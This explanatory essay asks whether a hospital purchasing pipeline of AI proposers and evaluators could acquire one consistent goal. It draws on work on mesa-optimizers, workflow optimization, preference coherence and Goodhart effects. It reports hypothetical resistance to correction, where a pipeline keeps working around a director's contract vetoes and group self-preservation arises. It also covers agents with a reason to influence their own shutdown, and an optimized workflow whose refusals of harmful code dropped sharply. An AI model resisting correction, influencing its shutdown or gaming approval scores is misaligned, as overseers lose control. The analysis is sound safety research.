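Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the whole predicts its future better than the sum of the members' separate contributions. Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of members, and how much sets of three members revealed about the whole group's next result.

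He applied these measures to a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to react differently from one another.

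The main experiment used groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. The plain condition gave the agents only the rules and advice on guessing. The second also gave each agent a persona, including an occupation and personality. The third combined the personas with an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Riedl repeated the experiments with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

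He found some synergy in all three conditions, but only personas combined with the instruction to think about the others produced what he calls goal-directed complementarity. In that condition, agents took on more distinct and stable roles, and the guesses of any three agents typically carried information about how far the group would miss the target in the next round, whereas in the other two conditions this information was around zero. Results were broadly similar across the larger models, but agents running the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly stayed stuck in the back-and-forth guessing.

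The prompt in the third condition instructed agents to consider what roles the others might be playing and to adapt their guesses to complement the group. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can produce complementary behaviour without communication, but it does not show that agents behave this way unprompted. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

The results also depend on how the data are analyzed. On the whole-against-members measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups gave a significant result at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence from that measure depends on pooling the groups. The third condition was the only one to pass one version of the pairwise measure, but it clearly failed another. Riedl acknowledges that such quantities are hard to estimate from short games, that he studied only one task, and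 that measures that are mostly pairwise miss more complex coordination.

The hospital group would find this test even harder to apply. Three years of quarterly purchases give only eleven quarter-to-quarter steps, so the director would need weekly orders or many simulated quarters. The measure S could also mislead her. If all the evaluators judge plans mainly by price, their scores all predict much the same thing about next quarter's spending. Adding up these overlapping predictions can make S negative, even though such a pipeline may pursue a single goal more consistently than any other.

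A positive result shows that the parts are coordinated. It is evidence about whether the whole has one consistent goal only if the quantity the parts jointly predict is tied to that goal, as the group's distance from the target was in Riedl's game. It does not show that the pipeline searches for plans or resists correction. Riedl notes that synergy arises in very simple systems, including models of contagion.

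### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls behaviour emergent when a complex whole exhibits it and none of its parts does so alone. An accumulation of many small effects doesn't count. The paper divides emergent agency into emergent capabilities, which concern what the group can do, and emergent goals, which concern what its behaviour is directed towards. For example, a termite colony builds mounds proficiently even though a single termite may be unable to build one, so mound-building is an emergent capability. It is also an emergent goal if it is very useful to treat the colony as aiming to build a mound but useless to treat a single termite that way.

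Emergent capabilities and emergent goals can occur separately. Hammond and colleagues describe narrow systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Together, these systems might design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone, and they could do so at a user's request, without any goal of their own. An emergent goal requires no particular level of ability. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, though each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted posts.

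Following Dennett, they attribute a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict what the group does. The prediction test therefore fits their definition of emergent goals most closely, while the functional test fits emergent capabilities better. They call the subject speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Termite-inspired robots had built large structures without central coordination, but those robots were much simpler than advanced AI agents.

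Hammond and colleagues also suggest that agents could come to depend on one another so heavily that self-preservation becomes a subgoal of the group, though no member has it. In the hospital pipeline, this would be a form of the fourth property, resistance to correction. None of the four tests in its standard form detects this resistance, but the causal test can if the experimenter changes the means of correction instead of the price of supplies. Kenton and colleagues analyse an agent whose decisions a human may override, and find that its best policy generally depends on how the override works.

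Suppose the director announces that she will veto any contract longer than a year, and the next plans contain only one-year contracts. An obedient pipeline would make the same change, so she needs to look at what the new contracts achieve. If they renew automatically and carry heavy penalties for leaving, they tie the group to the same vendor as before. She can ban those terms too and run a few more cycles, returning the results to the proposers each time. If new terms with the same effect keep appearing, but stop when she removes the feedback, she has evidence that the loop is working around her corrections.

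## Is a propose-and-select loop an optimizer?

A pipeline that keeps finding ways around the director's corrections may be searching for them, or it may just be repeating what worked before. This difference matters under the best-known definition of an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through candidates, such as plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system does this. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. A program that compares many plans and returns the best one is an optimizer, even if the plans are simple.

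### Candidates, search and objective

The hospital pipeline has a space of candidates, since Hubinger and colleagues list plans among the things a system can search through. The ordinary software that connects its models searches this space by comparing the plans' scores and passing on the top five. The search is therefore internal to the pipeline as a whole, even if none of its models searches for anything.

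Game-playing programs work in a similar way. Hubinger and colleagues describe the best chess and Go programs of 2019 as hand-coded tree search combined with learned heuristics. A neural network rates how promising moves are, and conventional code uses those ratings to explore lines of play.

The pipeline fits the requirement for an explicit objective less well. Anyone can read the scoring prompts for cost, safety and legality, and the formula that combines the scores. But a language model told to rate a plan for safety gets most of its idea of safety from its parameters, and the director may never write down her reasons for choosing among the last five plans. The pipeline is clearly an optimizer up to the shortlist, but less clearly one when the director makes the final choice. It optimizes the approval score, and under strong selection the plans that score highest may not be the ones that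 best meet the wards' needs.

### Optimizers that training produces

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with optimizers that nobody intended to build. Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, and they call this process the base optimizer. If the network it finds also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer. Developers specify the base objective, which training uses to score networks, but not the mesa-objective, which the network uses to score its own options.

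The two objectives can differ because developers score a network by its outputs during training. In one of the paper's examples, developers reward a system for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A system that looks for doors and a system that looks for red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only when the developers move them to a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

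A pipeline that engineers write by hand is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because no training process produced its loop. The engineers can also read and edit its scoring rules. Both points support the proponents' case. Hubinger and colleagues give it further support by suggesting that building search into a system by hand could reduce the benefit of learning it, and that restricting the system's tasks could make learned search less likely. They mention using a collection of separate AI services, as Drexler proposed, to restrict the tasks.

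Their argument about restricted tasks comes with a small model. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The system faces N kinds of task, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can produce a system that applies x bits of its own search to whatever task it meets, at a cost of f(x) bits. It divides the rest among the N tasks, so each task receives

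(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits in total. One more bit of built-in search adds a full bit to every task, and its cost is shared among all N of them. It is therefore worth having whenever it costs training fewer than N bits. If it costs 50, training for ten kinds of task should leave it out and training for a thousand should include it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it suggests that the reassurance about narrow services doesn't extend to today's proposers, which are general language models trained on a wide variety of tasks. The paper also lists memory as a factor favouring learned search, and describes a hypothetical network that stores information from one episode to the next. A proposer that reads the hospital's log has a simple version of this memory.

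A proposer may therefore contain a mesa-optimizer, even though engineers wrote the pipeline around it by hand. The evaluators would then choose among plans already favoured by an inner search whose standard they couldn't inspect. If all thirty plans came from the same model, they could all be biased in the same way.

### When software designs the workflow

The pipeline as a whole becomes a mesa-optimizer when another process tunes its prompts, memory or workflow based on results. Researchers now do this routinely. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compiles 77 works on optimizing the workflows of language-model systems. Some methods keep the arrangement fixed and tune its parts, including prompts, choice of model, checking steps and rules for memory. Others change which components exist and what passes between them. Yue and colleagues summarise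 the usual aim as maximising the expected value of R − λC, where R is a score for the quality of the work, C is the cost of running the system, and λ sets how much cost matters. This objective gives no direct weight to anything that neither R nor C measures.

*AFlow* (2024) describes a program that represents a workflow as code. A language model proposes changes to the code, the program runs each new version on sample tasks, and a tree search selects which versions to develop further. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a "meta-agent" writes whole agent programs, tests them and keeps an archive of the strongest. More recent methods tune more of the system at once. *FlowBot* (2026) describes an outer loop that edits the workflow and an inner loop that readjusts each module to fit. *AgentFactory* (2026) searches over the underlying models as well as the workflow, and reports an average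 gain of 9.1% over existing methods on eight benchmarks. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a single agent does the tuning and keeps a file of what worked, what failed and what to try next. The process that designs a pipeline can therefore carry over state too.

In one experiment, this kind of tuning produced a propose-and-select loop. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, started AFlow with a one-step workflow in which a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answered the question. They ran twenty rounds of optimization on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and kept the workflow that performed best. That workflow generated three independent solutions and then selected among them in an "ensemble" step. Shao and colleagues don't call it a mesa-optimizer, but it fits the definition, because AFlow was the base optimizer, success on programming problems was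 the base objective, and the resulting workflow searched through its own candidate solutions.

The one-step workflow refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code, and the optimized one refused 5.6%. The share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The ensemble step tended to pick the more detailed solution, and in one case it chose code that could communicate with an attacker's server over a harmless simulation. An instruction to consider safety when combining solutions raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

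A rough calculation suggests that the selection step could explain much of this. If each trial independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the ensemble step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three trials did, which is 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. This is close to the observed 5.6%, but trials on the same request are unlikely to be independent, and the optimization may also have changed the prompts.

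AFlow's designers included an ensemble step among its ready-made building blocks, so AFlow did not invent selection. But *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) describes another test in which AFlow chose that step. A run of up to twenty rounds cost about 44 US dollars and produced a workflow that drafts a solution, refines it and then applies an ensemble step.

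A hospital group could also acquire such a workflow without running any search. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) reports that optimized workflows converge on a small family of structures for each domain. Its system, SWIFT, extracts lessons from earlier searches and writes a workflow for a new task in one pass, at about a thousandth of the usual cost per task. When the researchers replaced the name of every building block in its examples with a random string, SWIFT kept over 93% of its average performance, so most of the benefit came from how the blocks were arranged. A director who installed one of these workflows would be using the result of selection on other people's tasks, and her own log would contain no record of that selection.

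### How much a choice can add

If the pipeline is an optimizer, its strength matters. One objection to the open agency model is that choosing among finished plans gives people very little influence over what the plans contain. Choosing one plan from n supplies at most log₂(n) bits of information, so a choice between two plans supplies at most one bit and a choice among four at most two.

| What the pipeline does | Most bits its choices can supply |
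|---|---|
| Picks one plan from 30 | 4.9 |
| Picks one plan from 1,000 | 10 |
| Picks one plan from four billion | 32 |
| Writes 1,000 plans as 500 successive pairs, revising the winner each time | 500 |

A two-kilobyte plan takes up about 16,000 bits. Much of that is predictable grammar and stock phrasing, but even if only a tenth is real content, 1,600 bits is far more than ten. Adding more plans won't close the gap, because each doubling adds just one bit. A single choice would need more than 10³⁰ plans to supply 100 bits.

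With one-shot selection, the proposer therefore does most of the work of shaping the plan. The evaluators can choose among its plans, but they can't get one that it is very unlikely to write. For this kind of pipeline, critics who think the danger lies in the search for effective plans should look first at how the proposer was trained.

If the proposers write new versions of the winning plan and the evaluators choose again, each round can add another log₂(n) bits, so k rounds can add k × log₂(n). The process in the table's last row uses no more plans than the one in the second, but it can extract fifty times as much information. The pipeline reaches this maximum only if the proposers learn something new from each comparison and use it. Written criticism can add more than a choice does, since a sentence such as "split the dialysis order between two vendors" specifies part of the next plan.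 A log carries such sentences from one quarter to the next, so a loop that starts as a weak filter can strongly influence its plans after a few years.

A choice can matter a great deal even if it supplies few bits of selection. Selecting among three solutions supplies at most 1.6 bits, yet it may account for most of the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found. If one plan in a thousand contains a contract that is almost impossible to leave, ten bits are enough to pick it out. One-shot selection can't add such a contract to a plan, but it can make a rare contract common among the selected plans if the evaluators happen to favor other features of the plans that contain it.

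### Steering as well as choosing

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which he thought covered only part of what people mean by optimization. A selection process can try any candidate, get feedback on it and discard it, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one run, so it can't try several paths and keep the best. The missile adjusts its course using its sensor readings, and each adjustment affects which later ones are possible.

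The hospital pipeline selects within a quarter, because it loses almost nothing by rejecting twenty-nine plans. It controls across quarters, because once the group carries out a plan, it can't go back to January to try another. Demski observes that chess programs also combine the two, searching through many moves before making one that they can't take back. He considers this the best known way to build a powerful controller.

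Acting on the world also improves the next search, because the evaluators use invoices and shortages to correct their information about suppliers and wards, as happened after the dialysis surcharge.

Control also doesn't require search. If the hospital group dismissed its evaluators and carried out one plan each quarter from a single proposer, the loop would no longer compare candidates and would probably fail Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It could still steer purchases towards low prices if the proposer read the log and adjusted. Demski thinks systems begin to resemble agents before they contain any search, and gives plants as an example. He adds that a controller without search might be severely misaligned, though not through explicit plans to betray anyone. Cutting the feedback would therefore do much more to stop a pipeline from steering than removing the ranking of plans.

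A broader definition of optimization counts any physical system that tends to reach a small set of end states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it along the way. The system doesn't need to perform an inner search. A program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess qualifies, because it still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. Builders also qualify, because they replace a wall that goes missing overnight. Billiard balls don't, because nudging one changes where they come to rest.

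This definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, but it suits systems whose direction comes from no single part. A tree regrows after someone cuts off a branch, and no one part of the tree is clearly the optimizer. The same may be true of a pipeline whose spending returns to its old level after a supplier fails, a model is replaced and a new director arrives.

The broader definition also suggests a useful measure, the size of the smallest change that would redirect the system to a different end state. An engineer can give a robot a new destination by changing a few values in its memory, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all of its cells. A new pipeline resembles the robot, because one edit to the prompt redirects it. After several years it may be more like the tree, because the director would also have to change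 the state it has carried over.

### Does the label matter?

Calling a pipeline an optimizer does not show whether it is dangerous. A spreadsheet that picks the lowest of three quotes meets the definition, and nobody considers it dangerous. The danger depends on what the plans can do, what the score leaves out, and whether people can still redirect the loop. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

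But calling the pipeline an optimizer does help predict what will happen when the hospital group expands it. Going from thirty plans to ten thousand raises the selection pressure, even though the models are unchanged. The winning plan may be excellent, but it may also exploit a gap in the scoring that thirty plans were too few to reveal. The director's experience with the smaller pipeline would give her little warning of this. It can happen even if Drexler is right that none of the proposers has a goal of its own.

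## Can a pipeline of disagreeing evaluators have one consistent goal?

A pipeline optimizes a score that combines the verdicts of several evaluators, and designers often choose evaluators that will disagree. One might see this disagreement as protection, because if the evaluators for cost, safety and legality favor different options, perhaps the pipeline as a whole has no goal of its own.

Philosophers have asked the same question about companies, courts and states. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for agency, building on earlier work with Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how things should be, and a capacity to act on both. List thinks organised groups can meet these conditions, and he describes such groups as AI systems that run on "social" hardware. The hospital pipeline roughly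 meets all three.

Whether disagreeing evaluators produce one consistent goal depends on the rule that combines their verdicts. In List's account, disagreement among members doesn't count against group agency, as long as treating the group as an agent is still indispensable for explaining what it does. A company, for example, can pursue profit while its board disagrees about how. But List doesn't count every joint effort as a group agent. When workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

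### Approving a plan that most evaluators reject

Suppose three evaluators judge whether a plan is safe and whether it is effective, and all agree that a plan deserves approval only if it is both.

| | Is it safe? | Does it work? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second evaluator | Yes | No | No |
| Third evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

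Although each of the three evaluators is consistent, their majority votes contradict each other. Most agree that the plan is safe, and most agree that it works, yet most reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The pipeline can avoid the contradiction by counting only the final verdicts, in which case it rejects the plan. It can also count only the votes on whether the plan is safe and whether it works, and derive the verdict from those, in which case it approves a plan that two of the three evaluators reject.

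With a third premise, the pipeline can approve a plan that all three evaluators would reject. If approval also requires that the plan is legal, and each evaluator objects to a different premise, every premise still passes by two votes to one, so the pipeline approves the plan. List refers to formal results behind such cases, which show that a group can't in general stay consistent if it settles every question only by its members' views on that question.

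The director therefore can't predict the pipeline's decisions just by asking each evaluator whether it would approve a plan. She also needs to know the voting rule and who divided the decision into premises. To have a goal, the pipeline would have to rank plans against one another, not only reach a consistent verdict on one plan.

### Two evaluators with vetoes

Suppose the hospital group can buy dialysis supplies in three ways, and its cost and safety evaluators rate them as follows, with higher numbers better:

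| Plan | Cost rating | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Distant vendor | 2 | 1 |
| Nearby vendor | 3 | 2 |
| Two vendors | 1 | 3 |

Each evaluator vetoes any change to a plan it rates lower than the current one. A hospital that uses the distant vendor can switch to the nearby one, since both evaluators rate it higher. It can't switch to using two vendors, because the cost evaluator vetoes that change. A hospital that already has two vendors can't switch to anything else, because the safety evaluator vetoes every change.

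An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The group's vetoes can't be described as indifference, because using two vendors would then be worth exactly as much as using the distant vendor and exactly as much as using the nearby one. That would make the distant and nearby vendors worth the same, but the group prefers the nearby one. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and no single utility function describes them.

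John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses a committee choosing pizza toppings to show that such preferences can be sensible. A committee that needs unanimous agreement keeps what it has whenever its members disagree, so nobody can charge it for trading in circles. Wentworth argues that committees of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. His real-world example is a financial market, whose choices depend on how wealth is spread among its traders, which in turn depends on past trades. What a hospital ends up buying under the veto rule also depends on what it started with.

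A commenter on *Why Subagents?* pointed out that this argument depends mostly on the unanimity rule rather than on the division into parts. In the hospital example, if the cost evaluator lost its veto and the safety evaluator decided alone, the pipeline would still have both evaluators, but it would also have a complete ranking of plans.

### What the vetoes cost

Wentworth changed his mind four years later in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. They argue that components with vetoes can usually do better by agreeing to give up some of those vetoes, and that such agreements turn the group into a single utility maximiser.

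Suppose the group has twenty hospitals, ten with the distant vendor and ten with two vendors. Next quarter, the first ten can switch only to two vendors, and the other ten can switch only to the nearby vendor. The group has four possible policies:

| Policy | Average cost rating | Average safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| No hospital switches | 1.5 | 2 |
| All twenty switch | 2 | 2.5 |
| Only the distant-vendor hospitals switch | 1 | 3 |
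| Only the two-vendor hospitals switch | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Under the veto rule, no hospital switches, and both evaluators get a worse average than if all twenty had switched. The cost evaluator could agree to allow the first switch if the safety evaluator allows the second. Ten hospitals would then still have two vendors, and the other ten would use the nearby vendor instead of the distant one.

The bargain may need some randomness. If only five of the distant-vendor hospitals received an offer, letting everyone switch would leave the average safety rating at 2, so the safety evaluator would gain nothing. If the safety evaluator instead allowed five of the two-vendor hospitals, chosen at random, to switch, the average ratings would rise to 1.75 for cost and 2.25 for safety.

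With both vetoes lifted, the group ranks the nearby vendor first, the two-vendor option second and the distant vendor last. A utility function can describe that ranking. As in the discursive dilemma, no member holds the group's view, because the cost evaluator ranks the two-vendor option last and the safety evaluator ranks it first.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several ways it could fail. The parties might expect different offers, or bargaining might break down. Their simple version also assumes that the parties look ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they make the trades.

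A pipeline evaluator that runs on a fixed prompt can't sign an agreement and gains nothing from one. But a designer or a training process could complete the preferences instead, as *Why Not Subagents?* mentions. A director who sees ten hospitals stuck with the distant vendor will probably write a rule for breaking deadlocks. Software that tunes the workflow to raise average ratings could find the same rule, even if nobody decided that the pipeline should have a single goal.

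### Must a capable system have a single ranking?

The agreement looks like an instance of a much broader claim, the coherence argument. According to this argument, any system that doesn't maximise the expected value of some utility function will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the system cares about and better in none. Very capable systems won't waste what they value, the argument goes, so they must be utility maximisers.

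Supporters of this argument often say that theorems prove its first step. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems they cite and found that none does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness and doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it also assumes complete preferences. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bettor with inconsistent probabilities can be made to lose money for certain, constrain beliefs, not preferences.

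Thornley also explains how to tell a gap in an agent's preferences from indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make you choose it. If you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't help. The hospital director could test the pipeline this way by asking for a slightly cheaper version of the two-vendor plan. If a hospital with the nearby vendor still doesn't switch, the pipeline has a gap.

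Some philosophers think gaps are irrational because they expose an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the director has replaced the vetoes with her own judgement, and a hospital starts with the nearby vendor. In spring she is worried about safety and moves the hospital to two vendors. In summer she is worried about cost and moves it to the distant vendor, the only alternative on offer. The hospital's plan is now worse than its original one on both cost and safety. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses arguments of this general kind to defend every condition of expected utility theory, including completeness.

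Thornley replies that nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make the second trade. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. This policy would have stopped the summer switch, and it doesn't require the director to decide how much safety is worth in money. It does require remembering the options she turned down, so a pipeline that started afresh each quarter couldn't follow it. Carrying over state might let an old goal persist, but it also lets a pipeline avoid such trades without having one consistent goal.

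Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this reply into a formal rule. The agent compares whole plans instead of single steps, discards those that are dominated, and may pick any of the rest. A further condition rules out plans worse than ones it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids dominated strategies, even under uncertainty. For the twenty hospitals, a rule of this kind would discard only the policy in which nobody switches. The other three would remain open, and the group would never have to rank two vendors against the nearby one. Petersen thinks *Why Not Subagents?* goes wrong by assuming a choice rule that passes up such gains.

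In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that once the agent has picked its plan, it behaves exactly as if its preferences were complete. The hospital table supports him for any single quarter. If cost and safety had equal weight, all twenty hospitals would switch. If safety had four times the weight of cost, only the distant-vendor hospitals would switch, and with the opposite weights, only the others would. So a single goal could explain whichever policy the director picks. But she can pick a policy with different weights next quarter, and then no fixed weighting would explain both choices.

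Petersen also shows that repeated choices need not close the gaps in an agent's preferences. The gaps don't close at all if no new options appear, and they can close only so far if new ones do. However, he distinguishes a single agent with incomplete preferences from a group agent made of several parts, and says that his results don't depend on the agent having parts. For a pipeline, his results show that a designer could avoid waste without giving the whole a single ranking, but not that designers will do so.

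The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preference gaps to make AI systems safe to shut down. A system with a gap between shutting down and carrying on would have no reason to spend resources on causing or preventing a shutdown. One case discussed under Petersen's post involves an agent that has no preference between A and B but can trade A for B, and then B for an improved version of A. A commenter argued that a far-sighted agent would accept B to get the improved A. If B involved being shut down for a while, the agent would then have a reason to influence its own shutdown. Petersen answered that his rule equally permits the agent to stop at B and that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements, but neither convinced the other.

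### Averages, vetoes and a final chooser

Competition and tuning push a pipeline towards a single goal because they penalise waste, and a single ranking is the easiest way to avoid waste. It isn't the only way, so the pipeline won't necessarily end up with one goal. Some ways of combining the evaluators' verdicts impose a single ranking from the start.

Averaging the evaluators' scores is the most direct way to give the pipeline one consistent goal. Once each plan has one number, the pipeline can compare any two plans, however much the evaluators disagreed. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that having several objectives doesn't make options impossible to compare unless preferences are incomplete. An average of cost, safety and legality scores is therefore a single goal, and it stays the same unless someone changes the weights or the evaluators.

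Combining evaluators is harder when they also disagree about facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites a known result about groups in which everyone maximises expected utility. If such a group always respects its members' unanimous preferences, it can give every member positive weight only when they share beliefs. Evaluators with different forecasts of vendor failures might therefore not combine into a single consistent maximiser, even with fixed weights.

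Gaps can also disappear before anyone combines the verdicts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers usually collect human preference data by making people choose between two answers, with no option to say that the answers can't be compared. An evaluator trained on such data will probably rank almost anything, and requiring human evaluators to give a score out of ten has much the same effect.

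Vetoes preserve gaps, but they also protect whatever the group is already doing. If the director wants to cancel an arrangement with two vendors, the safety evaluator can block her every quarter, and the pipeline may look to her as if it is defending its goal. She would do better to let evaluators veto new commitments but not her decisions to cancel existing ones.

If one person makes the final choice, the pipeline's goal is about as consistent as her choices. Her judgment has no effect if she always picks the plan with the highest average rating. But if she sees the separate ratings, and the software removes only plans that are worse than another on every count, she decides how to trade cost against safety and can change that decision later. This arrangement gets most of the benefit of Wentworth and Lorell's bargain without writing a permanent ranking into the pipeline. It takes her more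 time than using a single score, which is presumably why many organisations would choose the score.

Even a complete ranking needn't make a pipeline dangerous, since it may cover only a narrow task, as Drexler argued about translation services. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) adds that a utility function can cover actions as well as results, so a trading system could prefer making no trade to making an illegal one. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales suggests that the goals an advanced system is likely to develop sometimes matter more than how it makes decisions. The hospital pipeline could rank every possible dialysis order and have no preference about who controls next year's budget, unless its evaluators happened to give higher ratings to plans that secured control of that budget.

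## What happens when plans are selected for being approved?

The evaluators in the hospital pipeline can rate a plan only as it appears to them, so a plan can win because it is good or because they overrate it. Once software ranks plans by approval score, the score becomes a target. According to Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure.

### Why the winner disappoints

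Let V be a plan's true value, meaning how well it would serve the wards, and let E be the evaluators' error. The approval score S is

S = V + E

Suppose that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. Someone who sees only the score should then expect part of it to be real:

expected V, given S = S × Var(V) ÷ [Var(V) + Var(E)]

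Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of any high score is error.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 plans scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6, of which 2.3 is real and 2.3 is error. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the winner scores about 7.2, but only a fifth of that, or 1.4, is real.

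| Number of plans | Winner's score (error SD 1) | Real part | Winner's score (error SD 2) | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

Plans that win under the less reliable evaluators have higher scores but lower value, so a director who compared two sets of evaluators by the scores of their winning plans would keep the worse set.

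Economists call this effect the winner's curse because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists two other names from research on management decisions, "post-decision surprise" and "the optimizer's curse". *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates several quantities that people confuse under these names. In the first example, the truly best of the 1,000 plans is worth about 3.2. The winner's score is 2.3 higher than its own value and 1.3 higher than the best plan's value. The hospital loses 0.9 by choosing the winner instead of the best plan.

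The winner is still worth choosing, since a random plan is worth zero on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same formula for dividing a score between value and error, and they observe that if this were the only problem, a higher score would always mean a higher expected value. The director can measure the inflation by having evaluators who took no part in the selection score the winning plan. If their errors are independent of the first evaluators' errors, their ratings will average 2.3 instead of 4.6.

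### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous, but some other kinds of error are. Suppose one supplier prices gloves individually and the others price them by the box. A plan that confuses the two may appear to cut the glove budget by 99%, which is more than any accurate plan could save. A distribution that produces such extreme values fairly often is called heavy-tailed. When a heavy-tailed error and a lighter-tailed true value add up to a very high score, the error usually accounts for nearly all of it.

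*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about a simple kind of selection, in which the system accepts a random option from those that score above a threshold. If error and true value are independent and the error has a much heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted options eventually falls back to the average for all options, despite their high scores. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

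In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which one applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and value are independent, and gives an example in which the largest errors occur on the worst options. In that example, optimization drives the true value towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Purchasing plans could easily behave this way, since a plan that leaves out a necessary cost is both overrated and bad.

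Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were roughly normally distributed. This suggests light-tailed errors, though Kwa and colleagues think the errors and the true values are probably not independent in practice. An evaluator that extracts prices from a spreadsheet could also have much heavier-tailed errors than a reward model that rates prose.

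### The curve that rises and falls

Generating n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-n. Researchers measure its selection pressure by how far the winners differ, as a population, from ordinary outputs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and for best-of-n it equals

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms and a unit called the nat. To see where this comes from, give each plan a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of ordinary plans that score below it. An ordinary plan is equally likely to have any rank. The winner's rank has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 plans must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density among winners. That is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

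Choosing the best of 30 plans applies 2.4 nats of selection pressure, choosing the best of 1,000 applies 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 applies 10. The pressure grows slowly because it rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of plans, which is also why a choice among finished plans supplies few bits.

Gao and colleagues used this measure in 2022 to find out what happens to true quality as the pressure increases. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then used a small model to pick the best of n answers, and checked the picks with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

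R = d × (α − β × d)

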